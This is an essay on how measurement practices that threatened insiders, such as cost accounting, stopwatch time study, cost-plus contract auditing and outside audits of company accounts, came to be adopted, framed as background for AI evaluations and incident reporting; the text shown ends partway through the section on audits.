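# How measurement practices that threatened insiders came to be adopted, and what this suggests for AI evaluations and incident reporting

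## What disruptive measurement is and why insiders resist it

Measurement of work is disruptive when its results can deprive insiders of money, standing, autonomy or excuses. Insiders are the managers, professionals or workers whose performance is measured and whose cooperation the measurement requires, such as a surgeon whose patients' deaths a hospital counts or a department head whose costs an accountant adds up. These practices are hard to introduce because the people with the most to lose from the figures often also keep the records, run the machines or control access to the site.

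Since the 1880s, organizations have adopted many measurement practices that threatened insiders. Factories took up cost accounting, which shows which departments lose money, and later control charts, which plot samples of output and show when a process has gone wrong. Internet companies run randomized experiments, which show that most of their new ideas do not help. The newest cases concern artificial intelligence. In a third-party evaluation, a body independent of an AI developer tests its model or checks its safety practices. In incident reporting, developers and others disclose what went wrong. In both, AI developers are the insiders whose work is examined, as foremen and surgeons were before them.

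An adoption path is the main force that gets a practice into use. Five of them recur.

| Adoption path | What gets the measurement into use | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Purchaser requirement | A large customer makes it a condition of buying | A carmaker buys parts only from suppliers that chart their own defects. |
| Legal requirement | A law, regulator or exchange rule makes it compulsory | US securities law obliges listed companies to publish accounts that an outside auditor has checked. |
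| Protected reporting | Insiders supply information in return for confidentiality, limited immunity, or both | An American pilot who reports a mistake to a confidential system run by NASA can escape a penalty for it. |
| Demonstration | A small team proves its worth on real cases and others ask for it | Two engineers test a change to one web page, show colleagues what it earned, and soon have a queue of requests. |
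| Rival pressure | Competitors who use it win, and the rest follow | American manufacturers turned to statistical quality control in the 1980s after losing customers to Japanese firms that relied on it. |

An organization can also adopt a measurement practice without getting its intended benefits. Surface adoption means having the practice on paper while decisions go on as before, as when a factory hangs control charts on the wall but never stops a machine because of one. Gaming means improving the measured number without improving what it stands for, as when a teacher drills pupils on the exact questions from an upcoming test.

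### Ten projects

Resistance is easiest to understand as an incentive problem. Suppose a manager runs ten projects that cost $1M each. Three return $3M each, and the other seven return nothing. Now suppose the manager tests every project early, at $0.1M each, and stops each failure once it has cost $0.2M.

| | Without tests | With tests |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on three successes | $3.0M | $3.0M |
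| Spending on seven failures | $7.0M | $1.4M |
| Cost of tests | $0 | $1.0M |
| Total spending | $10.0M | $5.4M |
| Returns | $9.0M | $9.0M |
| Result for the division | $1.0M loss | $3.6M gain |

The division is $4.6M better off, but the manager has lost nearly half the budget, and in many organizations staff, salary and rank depend on the budget. The tests also recorded seven failures. Before the tests there was only one disappointing total, which the manager could blame on the market or another department.

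The manager in this story need not be lazy or dishonest, and the problem has no easy fix. The owners could let the manager keep the $10M and spend the savings on new ideas. Each idea now costs $0.54M on average to try, so the $10M would pay for eighteen or nineteen in all. If the new ones were as good as the first ten, the division would gain about $6.7M. This would restore the budget, but it would also raise the number of recorded failures from seven to about thirteen.

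The psychologist Donald Campbell (1976), in *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change*, found the same fear among the administrators of American social programs. In the political climate of the time, evaluating a program meant evaluating the agency and its directors, who had good reason to expect poor results. Governments tend to give special programs the problems that ordinary institutions have failed to solve, and then to underfund them. Advocates also have to exaggerate to get a program launched, so even a good program falls short of its promises, a problem Campbell called the "overadvocacy trap".

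He proposed two remedies. First, evaluators should refuse to assess persons and should assess only policies that any well-meaning administrator could run. He admitted that he recommended this partly out of cowardice, since administrators who feel threatened can sabotage a study. Second, advocates should justify a program by the seriousness of the problem and promise to try something else if the first answer fails. Shaver and Staines objected that a leader who professes only tentative faith in a program will get a half-hearted effort from everyone else. They had a point, since a manager who announced in advance that seven of ten projects would probably fail would have little to fear from the tests but might never have obtained the $10M.

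### When ignorance pays

*It pays to be ignorant*, by the development economist Lant Pritchett (2002), turns this kind of reasoning into a formal model to explain why governments and aid agencies so rarely produce reliable evidence on whether their programs work. It argues that credible estimates can undermine an advocate's ability to raise money.

A blog post titled *This is the fourth summary and commentary on the essays* (2009) describes an advocate who wants as much funding as possible for a program and has three audiences. Core supporters ask for little proof, because they are altruistic or have a stake in the program, such as a delivery contract. The general public, in the middle, has to give up some of its own wealth. Hard-headed economists accept only randomized trials. The advocate can pay for a trial, or run a small pilot and spend the rest on publicity.

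Whether an advocate gains more from a trial or from promotion depends mainly on how well they privately think the program works and how generous the public is. A trial helps advocates of vaccination win support. For a program with modest or uncertain benefits, promotion brings in more support per dollar. If the public is not very generous, almost no program would win support on honest evidence, so nearly every advocate does better with promotion. Advocates of different causes may also tacitly agree to keep unfavorable results quiet, because anyone who leaks a rival's bad result can expect the same in return.

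*When Will We Ever Learn?* (2006), by a working group at the Center for Global Development, a Washington research institute, collects figures on the shortage that Pritchett set out to explain. Of the Inter-American Development Bank's 593 active projects in July 2004, 97 reported data on the people they served, and only 18 had data on people outside the program for comparison. Leading experts nominated 56 public health programs as major successes, but reviewers excluded 27 because nobody could document their impact.

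The working group accepted Pritchett's explanation and added others. Much of the benefit of a good study goes to agencies elsewhere that did not pay for it. Money for studies also often arrives too late. One Colombian program started work in some communities before anyone had collected baseline data. Ruth Levine, writing in Boston Review, blamed the career rewards that aid agencies give people who get programs running. The shortage of studies by itself therefore does not prove that advocates are avoiding results, since some shortage would exist even if all of them were eager to know.

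Still, the working group drew a useful prediction from Pritchett's logic. When the main danger is closure or a severe budget cut, a bad finding can do little further harm, and managers come to see testing as a chance to save the program. The manager of the ten projects, for example, would welcome tests if the owners were about to shut the division over its $1M loss. The economist Robin Hanson offers a related explanation for why companies drop prediction markets, in which employees bet on how projects will turn out.

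### Pressure from outside

Pritchett's advocates measure when they expect to look good or have nothing to lose. The historian Theodore Porter (1995) looked instead at the people who demand measurement. In *Trust in Numbers*, he argued that experts turn to numbers and fixed rules when outsiders distrust them. His cases include accountants and actuaries, whom most people would expect to favor numbers, in a chapter titled "Experts against Objectivity". In Triple Canopy's *The Greatest Number*, he explains that professionals left alone would apply their expertise flexibly and make exceptions where these seemed necessary. Criticism from skeptical outsiders pushes them into inflexible rules, and they often feel they have no choice.

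If Porter is right, measurement is adopted when outsiders no longer accept a profession's word. The profession may also consider the measure a poor one, because outsiders want something they can check, which is not always what experts find most informative. *Book review trust in numbers* (2024) connects this to the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen's argument that demands for transparency distort expert decisions by forcing them into a form non-experts can follow. Porter doubts that society gains when it trades judgment for rigor.

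Distrust is only one source of outside pressure. In *The iron cage revisited* (1983), the sociologists Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell named three pressures that make organizations in the same field grow alike. Coercive pressure comes from the state and from organizations they depend on. Mimetic pressure leads organizations to copy each other when they are unsure what works. Normative pressure comes from the professions, whose members learn the same methods in training and carry them from job to job.

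Purchaser and legal requirements are coercive. Rival pressure looks mimetic, but a firm under rival pressure follows competitors because they are winning, while a firm that merely imitates may copy a practice that does nobody any good. DiMaggio and Powell thought the state and the professions had replaced the competitive marketplace as the main driver of such change, which would make real rival pressure less common than managers like to think. One limit of their theory, as Boxenbaum points out in *Isomorphism, Diffusion and Decoupling*, is that it treats the spread of practices as a cause of similarity. Many later researchers reversed this and used similarity to explain the spread. We cannot tell which pressure led large firms to adopt a practice just from the fact that they all have it.

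The accounts differ on who adopts measurement first. Pritchett's model implies that the best performers volunteer, since they gain from proof that their work is good. In DiMaggio and Powell's account, the earliest adopters may be the organizations that depend most on a demanding funder or customer, whatever the quality of their work.

### On paper only

None of the three pressures requires that anyone use the results. Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, explained how an organization can have a practice and ignore it. They distinguished formal structure (the official offices, programs and rules) from daily work. Outsiders grant money and legitimacy to organizations with the expected structure, whether or not that structure improves the work. An organization that depends on this approval has reason to fear close inspection, which would only make its inefficiency public.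 It therefore lets its daily work diverge from its formal structure, which Meyer and Rowan called decoupling, and continues inspection as a ceremony. They wrote that hospitals "try to ignore information on cure rates" and that schools play down measures of achievement.

Surface adoption is decoupling applied to measurement, and it does not require fraud. Meyer and Rowan describe staff who mostly act in good faith, assume that their colleagues do too, and sort out problems informally. They suggest that decoupling is more likely where outsiders cannot easily judge the output. Buyers can inspect a car and governments can discredit one, but it is harder to do either with a high school graduate. When outsiders cannot judge the output, approval depends on having the right procedures, and a measurement practice is one more procedure to have. An output can also become harder to judge over time. American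 schools, they noted, once gave specific training that outsiders judged by strict standards of efficiency, but later moved to vaguer services and certificates. Their paper offers illustrations and propositions but no data on how often decoupling happens.

### When the resisters are right

So far the insiders look like the obstacle. Sometimes they are correct, because the measure is crude, costs too much or invites gaming.

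Testing can cost more than it saves. If only one of the ten projects had been a failure, the tests would have cost $1M to save $0.8M. Errors would cost more, because each good project that a faulty test stops loses the division $2.2M (the $3M return less the $0.8M it did not spend). Two such errors would wipe out nearly all of the $4.6M improvement, and a third would leave the division worse off than if it had never tested. Whether testing is worthwhile therefore depends largely on how many projects fail and how good the test is, and insiders may know both better than the people proposing it.

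Using a measure as a target can also make it less reliable. In the early 1970s central banks began to set policy by whichever measure of the money supply had most reliably tracked national income, and hence inflation. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, seemingly most severely for the measures the banks had chosen. The British economist Charles Goodhart remarked at a conference in Sydney that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone uses it for control. In *Goodhart's law* (2018), a reposting of his own account, he calls this a "humorous, throwaway line" based on limited observation. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave it its best-known form: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Goodhart adds that authorities who set a target also want to claim success, so they may overlook manipulation when they see it.

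Campbell had separately reached a similar law, that the more a society uses a number to make decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt the number, and the more the number distorts the work it is supposed to monitor. Under pressure to raise the share of crimes they solved, American police departments used plea bargaining to give lighter sentences to burglars who confessed to extra burglaries, including some they had probably not committed. In Texarkana, contractors who earned their fees by raising pupils' test scores taught the answers to the test. Soviet nail factories made large nails when their target was total weight and small ones when it was the number of nails. Campbell conceded that his evidence was mostly anecdotal.

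These cases involve cheating, but measurement can also misdirect honest effort. Holmström and Milgrom (1991) showed that rewards for measurable tasks can draw effort away from tasks that are harder to measure, and *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery* (2026) applies this result to scientific publishing. Pritchett, who criticizes those who avoid evaluation, also objects to crude evaluation. *“Rely (only) on the Rigorous Evidence” is Bad Advice* (Pritchett, 2023) attacks the habit of averaging the studies that pass a threshold of rigor and then using the average to guide decisions across very different countries.

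This counts only partly in the resisters' favor, because insiders' confidence in their own work is also a poor guide. Three quarters of US school districts had adopted the anti-drug program DARE when randomized studies found it ineffective, according to the Center for Global Development. Advocates of Scared Straight, which took at-risk teenagers to visit prisons, said that rigorous evaluation was unnecessary, and nine randomized experiments then showed that it increased delinquency. The cheating in Texarkana came to light because of an outside evaluator, and Campbell himself concluded that societies should build more such watchdogs. An insider who objects to a particular measure and can name a better one deserves a hearing, but an objection that would apply to any measure probably comes from the incentives of the ten-project manager.

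### Two tests of adoption

An organization can adopt a practice on paper, so the number of adopters is little evidence of whether the practice changes decisions. Pritchett teased the promoters of randomized trials on this point in a birthday message, which Blattman reproduced in *Lant Pritchett’s fondest 10th birthday wishes to the Poverty Action Lab*. He called their belief that trials would lead to better policy "entirely faith-based". Researchers have since begun to study directly whether evaluations affect policy. *How Research Affects Policy*, for instance, measures what Brazilian mayors would pay to learn the results of evaluations.

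In every case from cost accounting to AI, two questions are a better test of adoption than a count. Did the practice change decisions? Did it outlast its sponsor (the executive, customer or official who introduced it)? The Indian charity Seva Mandir meets the first test. It gave a second teacher to 21 of its 42 education centers, chosen at random, found that test scores did not change, and spent the money on other programs. Mexico meets both. Early findings from its evaluation of Progresa, a program of cash payments to poor families, persuaded a new administration to keep the program, and in 2001 the country passed a law requiring impact evaluations of its social programs.

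## Cost accounting and time study, 1880s to 1930s

Cost accounting measures what each product, department or job costs a business. Ordinary accounts give a firm's total profit, which can be positive even when half its products lose money. A manager who knows what each product costs can drop unprofitable ones, change prices, or ask why one foreman's castings cost more than another's.

In the American factory of the late nineteenth century, the foreman organized the materials, hired and fired the workers, and recorded the costs himself, according to the historian Daniel Nelson's *Industrial Engineering and the Industrial Enterprise, 1890-1940* (1995). Engineers who wanted central cost records were asking him to give up much of his power and to supply the figures the plant manager would use to judge him.

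### Unit cost, overhead and variances

The simplest figure is unit cost, which is the total cost of making something divided by the number made. A foundry that spends $900 on 100 castings has a unit cost of $9. Materials and the wages of the people who work on a product are easy to trace to it. Overhead is everything else, such as rent, power and the superintendent's salary. The superintendent's salary can't be traced to individual castings, so the accountant has to choose a basis for dividing it among them.

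Suppose a factory has $1,000 of overhead and makes two products, A and B. Each takes 50 hours of labor, costs $700 in materials and wages, and brings in $1,500, but A needs 10 machine hours and B needs 90.

| | Product A | Product B | Factory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales less materials and wages | $800 | $800 | $1,600 |
| Overhead, shared by labor hours | $500 | $500 | $1,000 |
| Profit on that basis | $300 | $300 | $600 |
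| Overhead, shared by machine hours | $100 | $900 | $1,000 |
| Profit on that basis | $700 | $100 loss | $600 |

The factory earns $600 either way, but the manager of B now seems to run a losing line, although nothing in the workshop has changed. If most of the overhead goes on power and repairs, machine hours are the better basis, and the accounts based on labor hours had failed to show that B was using most of the money. If most of it goes on rent and salaries, the owners would be wrong to close B, because they would lose its $800 and still owe the $1,000, turning the factory's $600 profit into a $200 loss. B's manager will naturally argue for labor hours, and may be right even if the argument is self-serving.

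Writers on costing disagreed about the basis too. Fleischman and McLean report in *Management accounting* that Garcke and Fells, whose 1887 textbook was among the first on factory accounts, favored labor, and that this remained typical practice for decades. Church proposed in 1901 that a factory should use several bases at once, and Nicholson argued for machine hours in 1909.

A standard cost is what a product ought to cost, set before anyone makes it. The difference between the actual and the standard cost is a variance, which the accountant splits in two:

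Price variance = (actual price − standard price) × actual quantity

Quantity variance = (actual quantity − standard quantity) × standard price

Say the foundry expects each casting to take 2 pounds of metal at $3 a pound. It makes 100 castings, uses 220 pounds and pays $2.80 a pound. It has spent $616 on metal, $16 more than the standard of $600. The price variance is a saving of $44 ($0.20 × 220), and the quantity variance is an overrun of $60 (20 × $3). The difference between them is the $16.

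The split lets the owners credit the purchasing agent with saving $44 and ask the foreman to explain $60 of extra use, whereas the total would show only that metal cost $16 too much. The foreman may reply that the agent bought cheap metal that cracked, and the formulas cannot show whether he is right. Labor variances work the same way, with wage rates in place of prices and hours in place of quantities. Calculating them also requires someone to decide how many hours a job should take, which is why the history of costing became tied to stopwatch time study.

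### Mills, an armory and railroads

Factories kept cost figures long before there were textbooks on cost accounting. Fleischman and McLean describe an eighteenth-century Spanish royal textile mill that used standards to compare local workers with imported Dutch ones. Salaried managers, rather than owners who could watch the floor, ran the large New England textile mills of the early nineteenth century. These managers compared costs between mills, periods and products, and used the results to decide, for example, whether to make something or buy it.

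Accounting historians dispute how much these figures mattered. Keith Hoskin and Richard Macve consider the mills' reports too arbitrary in their allocations to be of much use. Thomas Tyson, who studied the same mills, concedes that the averaging was crude and that the mills had no norms for labor, but finds that owners used the figures for important decisions. Tyson has the stronger point if the test is whether a measurement changes decisions, because even a rough figure passes if an owner acts on it.

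Hoskin and Macve (2000), in *Knowing More as Knowing Less*, trace the origin of modern management to the measurement of people at the Springfield Armory in Massachusetts. Daniel Tyler, an officer, timed every step of musket making there in 1832, but the armory began to apply his findings only in 1841. Tyler had been a cadet at West Point, which constantly examined and graded its students in writing. So had George Whistler, who organized the Western Railroad in 1839, and Herman Haupt, who reformed the Pennsylvania Railroad in the 1850s. On this account the practice spread through men with the same training, much as DiMaggio and Powell would expect of a profession. Tyson replies that the armory already paid by the piece in 1815, and that falling prices and a surplus of skilled workers explain why managers could later demand more.

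### Dow Chemical's cost records

Few companies left enough records to show who read their cost figures. Dow Chemical did, and Margaret Levenstein's *The Use of Cost Measures* (1991) follows its reports and letters from 1890 to 1914.

In 1892 businessmen in Cleveland financed the Midland Chemical Company to exploit Herbert Dow's method of extracting bromine from Michigan brine. Its only regular report was a weekly list of cash received and spent, which the treasurer in Cleveland could use to catch theft but not to judge whether the plant was well run. In 1894 the company agreed to sell its entire output at a fixed and very profitable price to the two wholesalers who ran the bromine cartel, and interest in costs faded. The owners were collecting dividends of 2 to 3 percent a month, and a written cost figure might have leaked and weakened their position in negotiations. Years later Dow could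 not find any document that gave the cost of a pound of bromide.

One shareholder, vice-president J. H. Osborn, did want to know more. He complained that he learned only what the treasurer chose to tell him, so he had a form printed and persuaded the plant manager to fill it in. The reports ran for about a year and apparently stopped when Osborn went into semiretirement.

Dow had meanwhile lost his post as manager. At his next company, in 1895, he made every worker fill out a daily time card because he believed men try harder if they must account for their time. He then found that he could also use the cards to work out what each job cost. He founded the Dow Chemical Company in 1897 to make bleach from Midland's waste brine, and by 1900 it had absorbed Midland. Its cost system grew to have several layers.

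| Figure | Who used it | For what |
|---|---|---|
| Pounds of bleach per unit of electricity; chlorine lost in escaping gas | Plant managers | Running the plant from day to day |
| Cost per pound (materials, fuel, wages and other running costs) | Board of directors in Cleveland | Judging Dow and his managers |
| Net income on each product, from 1905 | Board of directors | Deciding which products to pursue |

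For the first two years bleach cost more to make than it sold for, and the investors pressed Dow about the gap. His weekly report gave the cost per pound but not the average selling price, and in his letters he preferred to write about his cheap electricity and the quality of his bleach. When bleach prices fell in 1903, during a large expansion, the board demanded weekly cash reports and began to review decisions it had previously left to him.

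In 1905 the auditors Haskins and Sells recommended that the company keep separate accounts for chlorine, electricity and water. The company had been using its income from all three to reduce the recorded cost of bleach, which made bleach look cheap and hid the profit on everything else. The company's bookkeeper, E. W. Bennett, objected that the business existed only to make bleach and bromides, but the company made the change, and bleach at once looked more expensive. By 1909 Bennett was telling the plant's managers that the latest system had proved their old idea of the cost of chlorine wrong. In 1913 the company decided to leave the bleach business and put its chlorine into more valuable products.

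The auditors also wanted the company to divide its fixed costs among its products, but it refused. It regarded the wells and the power plant as money already spent, whichever product used them. This is the argument for continuing to make product B. The Du Pont company, by contrast, regularly calculated a rate of return for each line.

The directors in Cleveland judged plant superintendents by cost per pound but did not show them the figures, for fear that competitors would learn them. The superintendents knew they were being judged this way. In 1912 one of them complained that his bromide plant was paying for brine it could not process because the chlorine plants were getting the electricity, and he asked the company to charge those plants part of the cost. This was the earliest quarrel between managers over the cost figures that Levenstein found. Dow himself thought bookkeeping was of little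 help on the factory floor. He wrote in 1908 that costs could rise in a thousand places and that bookkeeping could not show which one was at fault, so his staff tested the brine every half hour instead.

Dow's demand for the figures came from distant investors and, in Levenstein's view, from a strategy of selling many products in competitive markets. No customer or regulator required them, and Dow was not copying rivals with better books, so none of the five adoption paths quite fits. The historian Barry Supple, in a comment printed with Levenstein's chapter, thought this explanation made the outcome look too inevitable. He doubted that a business as small as Midland had needed elaborate reports, and asked why Dow's systems had stayed confused until 1905 if systems follow needs.

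### The stopwatch at Watertown

Dow's time cards recorded how long a job took, but Frederick Winslow Taylor wanted to know how long it should take. Taylor was an engineer from a wealthy Philadelphia family who joined the Midvale Steel Company in 1878. According to the encyclopedia article *Taylor and "Scientific Management"*, the machinists there had agreed on a pace for every machine that was about a third of what Taylor considered a good day's work. In the 1880s he began to time them. He divided a job into its separate motions, timed each with a stopwatch, added up the times for the necessary ones with an allowance for rest and delay, and paid a higher rate to workers who met the resulting standard. He also designed systems for planning work, storing tools and tracking costs. Chen and Pan (1980), in *Frederick Winslow Taylor's contributions to cost accounting*, consider his managerial approach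 to costing more important than any of his techniques.

The machinists had a reason to work slowly. Suppose a man earns 10 cents a piece and makes 30 pieces a day, for $3. A time study shows that he could make 50, which would earn him $5. His employer may then decide that $5 is too much for a machinist and cut the rate to 6 cents, so that the man has to make 50 pieces to earn the same $3. As long as he and his colleagues stay at 30, the employer does not learn that 50 is possible. Taylor condemned such rate cuts, but Nelson found that many managers made them anyway.

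The best-known fight over the stopwatch took place at a government factory. General William Crozier, who headed the army's weapons branch, admired Taylor's work. The Swedish essay *Den första strejken och dess följdverkningar* (2020) recounts that Taylor thought better of army officers than of naval officers, because army officers spent as much time on industrial problems as on military ones. Army workshops had already tried parts of his system on their own, with little resistance from workers.

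In 1909 Taylor's associate Carl Barth began to reorganize the Watertown Arsenal in Massachusetts, which made gun carriages. He started with the machines, the tool room and the planning of work. Stopwatch timing came later, reaching the foundry in August 1911. The molders there made sand molds and poured metal into them. After the first timing they met and drew up a petition against it. The next day, according to Hugh Aitken's *Scientific Management in Action*, one of them refused to be timed. The arsenal dismissed him, and the other molders walked out. They came back after about a week, but by then the dispute had reached Washington.

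The House of Representatives appointed a special committee to investigate, and Taylor testified before it in January 1912. *A Mental Revolution* (Nelson, 1992) quotes him insisting that scientific management was "not holding a stop watch on a man" but a change of mind among both workers and managers. He was defending himself partly against his own customers, because many machine-shop owners had adopted the stopwatch and the incentive wage but ignored the rest of his system, some of them to weaken unions. The committee recommended no law.

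The unions kept up the pressure, and in 1915 Congress prohibited the use of army and navy appropriations to pay any supervisor who timed a government employee with a stopwatch. The prohibition lasted until 1949, according to *Impact of World War II on cost accounting at the Sperry Corporation* (Fleischman and Marquette, 2003). Legal requirements usually compel measurement, but a legislature can just as easily forbid it, and in Congress the molders had found one with the power to overrule both the arsenal and the general.

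Aitken found it hard to say whether the arsenal ran better or more cheaply under the system. *Lessons from scientific management of US Army arsenals*, an Acquisition Talk blog post on his book, summarizes his main findings. The extra management raised overhead by at least 10 percent, though lower direct costs may have offset this. The reported savings on materials were largely bookkeeping, because the arsenal had replaced poor estimates with better ones that happened to be lower. The better estimates were useful in themselves, but Aitken compared counting them as savings to guessing that a man is six feet two, measuring him at five feet eight, and claiming to have made him shorter. The arsenal's earlier cost records were too poor to serve as a baseline, so neither Crozier nor the unions could prove their case from them.

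Private industry followed a similar but less dramatic pattern. Nelson reports that Taylor's immediate associates worked for nearly two hundred American businesses between 1901 and 1915. In a third of the factories, their other changes caused so much controversy that they never reached time study. Foremen lost much of their authority, while at least half of the workers were onlookers. The gains came overwhelmingly from fewer delays, better communication and incentive pay, and hardly at all from new ways of doing a job, so most of the benefit did not depend on the part of the system that caused the strikes.

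Consultants sold rate-setting because they were on short contracts and it could produce quick results. Charles Bedaux, a French immigrant who became one of the most successful consultants, gave no speeches and published nothing. He promised clients that he would save them more than he charged. Businessmen loved his system, but Fleischman and McLean note that workers in Britain and the United States responded to it with violent strikes.

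### War contracts, rate cases and trade associations

The First World War made the government a much larger user of cost accounting. When a government orders a new kind of gun, neither it nor the manufacturer can know what the gun should cost. EBSCO's *U.S. Government Begins Using Cost-Plus Contracts* dates one of the earliest American uses of cost-plus contracts to 1914, when the navy needed experimental guns. Under such a contract the buyer pays whatever the work costs, plus a margin. If the margin is 10 percent, a firm that spends $100 earns $10, and a firm that lets the cost rise to $150 earns $15. The buyer therefore has to inspect the firm's books and decide what counts as a cost. Here the purchaser required cost accounting, but the contract rewarded the seller for reporting higher costs.

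In July 1917, three months after the United States entered the war, a conference of American government departments recommended fixed-price contracts instead of cost-plus ones. The US Department of Commerce's *Uniform contracts and cost accounting definitions and methods* (1917) noted that Britain had abandoned cost-plus wherever it could. Fleischman and Marquette cite an estimate by the financier Bernard Baruch that American cost-plus contracts nevertheless cost taxpayers an extra $15 billion. The government banned such contracts in the Second World War.

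The British Ministry of Munitions sent accountants into its suppliers' factories. *Munitions Contracts* (1918), in the New Zealand newspaper Dominion, summarized a parliamentary committee's findings. After accountants had investigated costs, price cuts saved £3 million on the explosive cordite and £35 million on gun ammunition over two years. The price of one £7.75 million contract for gun equipment fell by £2 million. Another firm made a profit of £1.3 million on a £4 million order and another half a million on the next, then refused any arrangement pending an investigation of its books. Christopher Addison, a former minister of munitions, later said that the costing system had cut the bill for some manufacturers' shells by £400,000 a week, according to a newspaper report in the archive Papers Past. The ammunition savings are measured against the first year of the war, when prices were probably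 highest, so some of the fall would have come anyway as factories gained experience, but contractors still found it hard to defend high prices to a buyer who knew their costs.

Regulators could also use standard costs against companies. In 1910 the eastern railroads asked the Interstate Commerce Commission, which controlled freight rates, for an increase. The lawyer Louis Brandeis opposed them and called Taylor's associates to testify that better management would make it unnecessary. Brandeis also urged the use of standard costs in setting rates. If a service should cost a railroad $100 but actually costs $120, rates based on standard cost make the railroad absorb the $20 of waste instead of passing it on to shippers. The case made Taylor famous, and at Brandeis's suggestion Taylor's circle settled on the name "scientific management" for its methods.

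Trade associations had a different motive. Their members wanted competitors to measure costs properly, because a printer who counts paper and wages but forgets the rent may quote $80 for a job that costs $100, and the printer across the street must then match the price or lose the order. In printing and many other trades, the associations drew up uniform cost systems, under which every member counted the same costs in the same way. These systems could also help members keep their prices up together. During the Depression the National Recovery Administration, a federal agency, approved codes for whole industries, and many of them restricted sales below cost. Yet when Fleischman and Tyson searched the records of that agency, and of the board that had run American industry during the First World War, they found little evidence of standard costing.

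Cost accountants in both countries founded national associations in 1919. Anne Loft, the historian of British costing in this period, argued that the war had brought their work to prominence. Boyns (2005), in *Illuminating the darkness*, checked this claim against the archives of British firms and found it poorly supported. Both could be partly right, since the war could have created a profession large enough to found associations without changing how most companies calculated their costs.

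### How far practice lagged

For decades historians of accounting believed that scientific management had transformed costing by the 1920s. Economic historians, Marxists and followers of Michel Foucault all agreed that this had happened, though they disagreed about whether it was good. They had good reason to believe it, because engineers and accountants had published a great deal on standard costs between 1900 and 1930.

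Richard Fleischman merged three lists of companies that Taylor and his colleagues had named as examples of their methods. Without duplicates, the lists contained 80 firms, out of thousands of large American businesses. The economist Robert Hoxie had visited 30 such firms in 1915 and found none that used all of any system. In a 1938 survey of how manufacturers valued unfinished goods, only 152 of 818 used standard costs. As late as 1942, the president of the American cost accountants' association was astonished at how many members knew the vocabulary of standard costs but not what it meant.

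Each of these figures has a weakness. The figure of 80 covers the firms that Taylor's circle mentioned, and Nelson's count of the circle's clients is more than twice as high. Harrington Emerson, a former associate of Taylor's who set up a rival business, had over two hundred clients by 1925, although his staff mostly sold them time studies and wage plans. The 1938 question would have missed a factory whose foremen worked to standards that were never entered in the ledger, and an accountant who cited the survey in 1940 called it inconclusive. But the errors would have to be very large for the old view to be right. Even if Taylor's and Emerson's clients had all been different firms and had all adopted everything, they would have numbered about four hundred.

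The reasons practice lagged are less certain. Fleischman and Marquette mention union opposition and the argument that the systems were too complex and expensive for most firms. Managers may also have had little need for cost figures. At Dow Chemical, they could run a complicated plant on physical measures and needed cost figures mainly to answer to their board.

The published literature can understate or overstate what firms actually did. Historians long assumed that British factories of the industrial revolution had no real cost accounting, largely because nobody at the time was writing about it, until researchers examined the firms' records and found a great deal of it. In *The Search for Standard Costing in the United States and Britain*, Fleischman, Boyns and Tyson (2008) conclude that the practice of standard costing caught up with the literature only after the Second World War, more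 than forty years after Taylor set out his system in *Shop Management*.

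## Outside audits of company accounts, 1900 to 2002

A company could usually ignore standard costing without answering to anyone, but shareholders and banks relied on its published accounts when they decided to invest or lend. Managers write those accounts, which are also the main evidence of how well the managers have done. In an outside audit, an accountant who does not work for the company checks a selection of its records against evidence, judges whether the accounts give a fair picture, and signs an opinion for people who will never see the books. The managers are the insiders whom an audit threatens, because they may have to report a lower profit or explain a missing payment. The auditor cannot work without their records.

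### How an audit works

Auditors of a large company cannot check every entry, so they first study its internal controls, such as a rule that one clerk approves a payment and another makes it. They then test a small sample of entries, or a larger one where the controls look weak. They check each sampled entry against something outside the ledger, such as a bank statement for cash, a customer's written reply for a debt, or goods on a shelf for stock.

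The next step requires judgment. The usual rule was to value stock at cost or market value, whichever was lower, but the rule could be applied to the stock as a whole or to each lot. Suppose a merchant holds two lots of cloth that cost $100 each, and one is now worth $70 and the other $130. Together, the lots cost $200 and are worth $200, so the stock is valued at $200. Separately, they are valued at $70 and $100, or $170 in total. A $20 profit by the first method becomes a $10 loss by the second.

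Accountants accepted both methods. In 1932 a committee of the profession's national body proposed that companies remain free to choose between them, provided they disclosed their methods and kept to them from year to year (American Institute of Accountants, *Audits of Corporate Accounts*, 1934). The standard audit report that followed replaced "we certify" with "in our opinion" (Wiesen, *The Securities Acts and Independent Auditors*, 1978).

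Sampling catches honest errors in a company's accounts much more reliably than it catches fraud. Suppose a company has 10,000 invoices and its clerks have made honest mistakes in 300 of them. An auditor who picks 100 at random has about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one mistake. If a manager has instead forged ten large invoices, the same sample has less than a 10 percent chance of including any of them. The manager will also have forged shipping receipts to match, so a forged invoice may pass even if the auditor picks it.

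Auditors did not promise to catch every fraud. A passage from 1939 in the American Institute of Accountants' *Statements on auditing procedure, no. 1-24* (1948) explains that an ordinary audit is not designed to discover all thefts, because checking every transaction would cost most businesses far more than it was worth. The Institute relied mainly on internal controls to catch dishonest employees, but such controls are less useful against the executives who run them.

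### Audits before the law

Before 1933, no federal law required most American companies to have an audit. Bourveau, Breuer and colleagues (2021), in *Public Company Auditing Around the Securities Exchange Act*, used software to search the annual reports of 1,528 public companies for auditors' statements. The share of companies with an audit rose from under 30 percent in 1900 to about 80 percent in 1933.

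The usual explanation for voluntary audits is that managers needed to raise money from investors. Investors who cannot tell honest accounts from false ones will pay less for any company's shares, so an honest manager gains by hiring an auditor. This resembles Pritchett's reasoning about advocates and suggests that the best companies should have volunteered first. Yet the companies that never had audits were larger and more profitable than those that did. Their shares changed hands less often and they were more likely to pay dividends, so they probably had less need to attract new buyers. This fits DiMaggio and Powell's view better, that the organizations most dependent on outsiders adopt first. The comparison is imperfect because the companies without audits probably include railroads, whose books federal examiners already inspected.

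The purchaser requirement is the closest of the five adoption paths to this case. Few investors were large enough to insist on anything, but the New York Stock Exchange was. Its president, Richard Whitney, had occasionally asked listed companies for honest and complete statements, and many had disregarded him, according to Time magazine. From April 1932 the Exchange asked every company applying for a listing to agree to future audits, and from July 1933 each application had to include audited accounts for the latest year. Whitney also wrote to companies already on the Exchange that employed auditors, asking among other things whether the auditors had received all the information they needed. Most of these companies replied. But Binz and Graham (2022) point out in *The Information Content of Corporate Earnings* that the new rule did not bind companies that had listed earlier.

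### What the law added

The Securities Act of 1933 required audited accounts from companies selling new securities. The Securities Exchange Act of 1934 created the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which soon required audited annual reports from most companies listed on stock exchanges.

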